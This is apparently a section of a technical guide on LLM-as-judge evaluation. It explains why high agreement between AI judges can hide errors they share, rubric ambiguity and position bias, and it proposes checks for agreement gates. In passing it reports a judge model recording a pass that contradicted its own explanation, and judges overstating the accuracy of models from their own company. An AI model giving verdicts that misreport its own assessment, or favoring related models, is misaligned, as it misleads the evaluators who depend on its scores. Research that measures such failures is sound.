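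## Why judges can agree and still be wrong

The judges in ValueBlindBench gave terse but correct rationales very low scores. An agreement coefficient can't show whether those scores are right, because it compares the judges only with one another. If they all make the same error, the coefficient counts it as agreement.

### Three judges with the same bias

Suppose 50 of 100 outputs deserve a 4 for accuracy and the other 50 deserve a 2. Half of the outputs are polished and half are plain, and polish is only loosely related to accuracy:

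| | Deserves a 4 | Deserves a 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Plain | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Judges A, B and C are all swayed by style. They give polished outputs a 4 and plain ones a 2, but each judge makes four random slips, two on polished outputs and two on plain ones. No two judges slip on the same output, and half of each judge's slips happen to produce the right score.

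Any two judges match on 92 outputs. Each uses the two levels equally often, so chance agreement is 0.50 and

κ between judges = (0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.84

Each judge gives the deserved score to only 60 outputs, so

κ with the truth = (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20

Weighted kappa gives the same values because the judges use only two levels. A majority vote removes the slips but still gives the wrong score to 40 outputs.

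Judges that agree can even rank two models in the wrong order. If only 20 of the polished outputs and 30 of the plain ones deserved a 4, kappa between the judges would still be 0.84, but kappa with the truth would be −0.20. If one model wrote all the polished outputs and another wrote all the plain ones, the judges would score the worse model well above the better one.

### Where shared errors come from

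Judges from different companies may have learned from the same material. Perplexity's Decider, a model that scores outputs against rubrics, is built on an open Qwen model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) notes that Decider's published training code uses an OpenAI model to label some examples. Decider and an OpenAI judge on the same panel would therefore be less independent than readers might expect of judges from different companies.

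When models make the same errors, the connection between them is often unknown. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. One model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they chose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found no public statement of any relationship between the two.

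Judges can also favor the same kinds of writing. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), judges scored a pitch for an after-school tutoring company in China, where a 2021 policy had banned such businesses. Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9, and both praised its professional presentation. Song and colleagues then had each judge write down relevant background knowledge and its own rubric before scoring. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

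With this procedure, the average correlation between judges on DeepSeek-R1's writing fell from 0.643 to 0.426. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement rested on surface features. The pitch is a convincing example, but each judge was now using a different rubric, so the correlation may have fallen because the judges were scoring different qualities.

A vague rubric can make judges' shared preferences matter more. If it lists "high quality" as a criterion without specifying how much a factual error should lower the score, each judge has to decide. Models with similar training may well decide the same way, and the evaluator will see high agreement even though the rubric gave no guidance on the penalty.

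### How many judges a panel is worth

When judges share errors, a panel contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of judges is

n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

A panel's effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much from sample to sample as the panel's does. In the polished-and-plain example, the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.83, so the three judges are equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges.

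Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the error correlation ρ for nine judges from seven model families. The judges classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average ρ was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

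If every added judge had the same correlation with the others, the effective number could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli presents this as a limit on panels of current models, but it depends on which models the evaluator adds. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 pairs of responses with a known preferred response:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
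|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three judges from different companies shared more of their errors than the three Gemini models did. They had the lowest effective number but the most accurate majority vote. An evaluator who chose a panel only for its effective number would pick the 11-judge panel and get slightly less accurate verdicts.

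Some of the 0.56 may come from mistakes in the benchmark. When a label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly appear to make the same error. This raises the measured correlation most when real errors are rare. If two judges each erred independently on 5% of pairs and 3% of the labels were wrong, their measured error correlation would be 0.33 rather than 0. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among open-weight judges, but those judges made far more errors of their own.

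Other studies also find that models make the same mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

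The highest figure is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasts, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the human range comes from earlier research on other questions. Surprising events also push everyone's forecast errors in the same direction, so a high correlation doesn't necessarily mean the models reason alike.

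Shared errors also affect significance tests, because ten judges scoring 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes but not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of responses using one test that counted every vote separately and another that used one result per pair. On one type of task, the first test found a significant difference that the second did not in 28% of the samples. Evaluators should therefore average the judges' scores for each output before testing for a difference between models.

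### Choosing judges from different families

Using judges from different model families is the usual remedy, but its benefit is often small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that explains why. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

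p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%. Halving each judge's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces the share to 4.2%.

Those correlations are close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured when they read verdicts from the internal activity of 15 open models. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another method of reading the verdicts, the rate was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs.

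### Clarifying the rubric

After a panel misses its agreement threshold, the evaluator can rewrite the clauses that divide the judges. Han and Kim tested this in a preregistered experiment with five judges (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) and 129,770 requests. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the clauses the judges disagreed on most, without seeing any human scores. In a control version, it rewrote the same number of other clauses.

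The table gives the change from the original rubric, with 95% intervals. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's rank correlation for summaries, the F1 score for medical conversations and Spearman's rank correlation for dialogue.

| Dataset | Change in alpha between judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
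| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR (dialogue) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha on SummEval from 0.577 to 0.646. A panel with a threshold of 0.60 would have failed before the rewrite and passed afterward, though its agreement with experts stayed about the same. Given the interval, a gain of more than about 0.02 in expert agreement is unlikely. Rewriting other clauses barely changed alpha, so the improvement came from choosing the disputed ones.

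The likely reason is that an unclear clause has several readings, and disagreement between judges doesn't reveal which one the experts used. The editor can settle on the wrong reading, and all five judges will then apply it consistently. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses and a small set of human labels to decide what those clauses should mean.

The other two datasets are weaker tests. Only 15% of the HealthBench items involved a rewritten criterion, and the apparent fall in human agreement there was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The judges already agreed fairly well on several USR dimensions, so there was less to improve.

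### Reliable judges with position bias

A stable preference also makes a single judge look reliable. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges over 118 runs, with about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. For 16 of the judges, they measured both test–retest reliability and position bias, a preference for answers in one position. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a reliability above 0.95 and a position bias of more than 10 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 12.5 points.

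High reliability doesn't rule out bias, but it isn't a sign of bias either, since the other 14 judges didn't combine the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a position bias of only 0.2 points, so evaluators can't assume that two models from the same company will behave alike.

A bias that judges share can inflate their agreement. Suppose two judges always choose the first answer, and both see the two answers in each pair in the same random order. They will pick the same winner every time, and kappa will be 1. If one judge sees the answers in every pair in the opposite order, they will never pick the same winner, and kappa will be −1.

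Judges that score one output at a time can't favor whichever answer comes first, but repeated runs still can't reveal a consistent bias, such as a preference for confident language. Norman and colleagues recommend combining repeated runs with swapped answer orders and at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.

### When judges agree more with each other than with people

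Rao and Callison-Burch compared agreement between judges with agreement between judges and human labels. Their main panel had three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted score and writes no text. The judges scored 5,003 combinations of an output and a criterion from seven benchmarks. Here are the average quadratic kappas for the seven datasets with ordinal scores:

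| Dataset | Between judges | Judges with labels | One rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE (learner essays) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| FED (single turns) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FED (whole dialogues) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| USR (Topical-Chat) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| USR (PersonaChat) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

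The judges agreed with each other more than with the labels on all seven. The panel would have passed a 0.60 threshold for agreement between judges on five of them, although the judges' agreement with the labels never exceeded 0.53.

The judges weren't necessarily wrong on all five, because human labels contain errors too, and noisy labels lower agreement with any judge, however good. On four of the six datasets with several raters, the judges agreed with the labels more than a single rater agreed with the other raters. The judges failed more clearly on ELLIPSE, where 36.3% of the human scores were at the top two levels, but no judge in the main comparison gave more than 4.2% of its scores at those levels.

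Rao and Callison-Burch consider whether the raters followed conventions missing from the rubric the judges read. If so, four judges who all applied the rubric literally would agree on scores that are too low. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test this explanation by adding the missing conventions.

The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven datasets and compared them with the three language models' verdicts on the same outputs. Of those 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. But on datasets with several raters, most of the errors were on outputs the raters had disagreed about, so some may be defensible scores.

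### Separating shared errors from noisy labels

To distinguish noisy labels from shared errors, an evaluator needs to know how well people agree with each other. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five models score 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Three people had also scored each answer. The first three columns below are average correlations between pairs of raters.

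The last column corrects for noise in the standard way, by dividing the judge–person correlation by the square root of the product of the other two correlations. A value of 1 would mean that the judges' common view of the answers matched the people's.

| Quality | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
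| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they seem to have been scoring something partly different from what people scored. The match between judges and people was better for task quality, where the rubric had requirements a rater could check. The correction assumes that judges' and people's random errors are unrelated, so the values are approximate.

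All three correlations must be between single raters. Mukherjee and colleagues show that comparing a judge with the average of three people, instead of with one person, raises the task-quality correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, which is higher than the correlation between two people. An evaluator who compared those last two correlations would wrongly conclude that the judge outperforms a human rater.

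### A divided panel of examiners

People sometimes disagree because the rubric permits two readings, and LLM judges may all adopt the same one. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three examiners and 26 LLMs the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam, five for each of three questions. Every grader also had the official grading rules and a model answer.

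Three answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The rules award 0 or 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 if the reasoning is good, but they don't say how to treat a missing citation. These are the scores out of 10 from the examiners and from three models the study examined in more detail:

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
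|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The three models mentioned the missing section every time but, like examiners B and C, treated it as a lesser fault than A did. Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers an average score in or near B and C's range, and three averaged between that range and A's. One averaged close to A's range, but none consistently scored as A did.

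Across all 15 answers, alpha was 0.77 for the three models and 0.36 for the examiners. The difference came almost entirely from the question with the missing citation. On the other two questions, alpha was 0.75 for both groups. A gate with a threshold of 0.667 would have passed the models, and readers would not have known that a qualified examiner would have failed these three answers.

This is a small study, with one dissenting examiner and three disputed answers to a single question. Saying that the models sided with the majority also simplifies the result slightly, because the three models' averages on the disputed answers were about 6, compared with 6.7 for B and 7.2 for C. But Akarajaradwong and colleagues identify a problem that could affect many evaluations. An evaluator who selects the judge that agrees best with the average human score will reject a judge that applies the rubric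 as the minority does, even if that interpretation is legitimate.

### When low agreement isn't error

Agreement can also be low when none of the judges is wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies "indeterminate" rating tasks, in which some items have more than one correct rating. For example, whether a comment is toxic may depend on context that the rater can't see.

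Suppose 35 of 100 comments are clearly toxic, 35 are clearly harmless, and either answer is reasonable for the other 30. Judges A and B agree on every clear case. When both answers are reasonable, A always says "toxic" and B always says "not toxic". They match on 70 comments, chance agreement is 0.455, and

κ = (0.70 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.45

Neither judge has made a mistake. The evaluator could discover this by asking each judge for every reasonable label instead of just one. Each judge would then select both "toxic" and "not toxic" for the 30 ambiguous comments, and they would agree on all 100 comments.

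Whether the gate should still fail depends on what the evaluator claims. Judge A labels 65% of the comments toxic and judge B labels 35%, so the evaluator shouldn't publish either figure alone. Both judges' labels support the claim that at least 35% are toxic and another 30% could reasonably be called toxic.

Forced choices can also lead evaluators to select the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial models to rate toxicity and compared ways of choosing the best one. The usual method reduces human ratings to one correct label per item. The judge chosen this way performed up to 34% worse than the judge chosen after allowing for several reasonable ratings. The experiment covered only one rating task, so the size of the loss may differ on other tasks.

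### Checks to add to an agreement gate

A gate needs four checks beyond agreement between judges, because each detects a different problem:

| Check | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels on a sample | Errors that all the judges share | Errors that people share too |
| Planted errors | Blindness to a known type of fault | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Judges from unrelated families | Biases specific to one family | Biases common to most models |
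| Results for each dimension | A weak dimension hidden by a good average | Shared errors within a dimension |

Human labels are the most important of the four. The sample that people check should include randomly chosen outputs on which all the judges agree, because checking only the disagreements, as evaluators often do, cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If people check 60 of these unanimous outputs and find no errors, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the error rate among them is below 5%. If the true rate were 9.1%, as it was for Kohli's unanimous verdicts, a sample of 50 would contain at least one error 99% of the time.

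At least two people, and preferably three, should score each output in the sample. Their disagreements show where the rubric can be read in more than one way, and their level of agreement gives a standard for the judges. The rule should set a minimum for the judges' agreement with people, for example by limiting how far it can fall below human–human kappa or by requiring the judges to pass the alternative annotator test.

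An evaluator can plant errors by changing one fact, number or citation in each of several good outputs while keeping the style the same. The judges in the polished-and-plain example would fail this test because they would still give the altered outputs a 4. The evaluator can also simplify the style without changing the content, which should leave an accuracy score unchanged. The evaluator should set a pass mark beforehand, such as a lower score for at least 18 of 20 outputs with planted errors.

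Even a few planted items can reveal an error that judges share. Han and Kim tested their judges on 30 invented items before the experiment. One criterion prohibited follow-up questions, but both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna passed a response that consisted only of questions. Haiku recorded a pass even though its explanation correctly described the response as failing the criterion.

For factual claims, Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to detect shared errors without labels. The evaluator asks the judges separately about two claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two judges accept both claims, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written verdicts, depending on the dataset. It can't catch judges who accept the false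 claim and reject the true one.

Judges from unrelated families are useful mainly because a judge may favor models from its own family. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. This is another reason to follow ValueBlindBench's advice to include a judge that isn't being ranked, ideally one from a family with no model in the ranking. The measured error correlations are too high to assume that judges from different families err independently, so the evaluator should use the human-labeled sample to calculate how often the judges make the same errors.

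The evaluator should report how well the judges agree with people on each dimension, as well as how well they agree with each other. Mukherjee and colleagues' judges agreed with people much more on task quality than on linguistic acceptability, and a single average would have hidden that difference. If the judges disagree with people on a dimension, the evaluator should withhold the ranking for that dimension, even if the judges' agreement with each other passes the kappa threshold.
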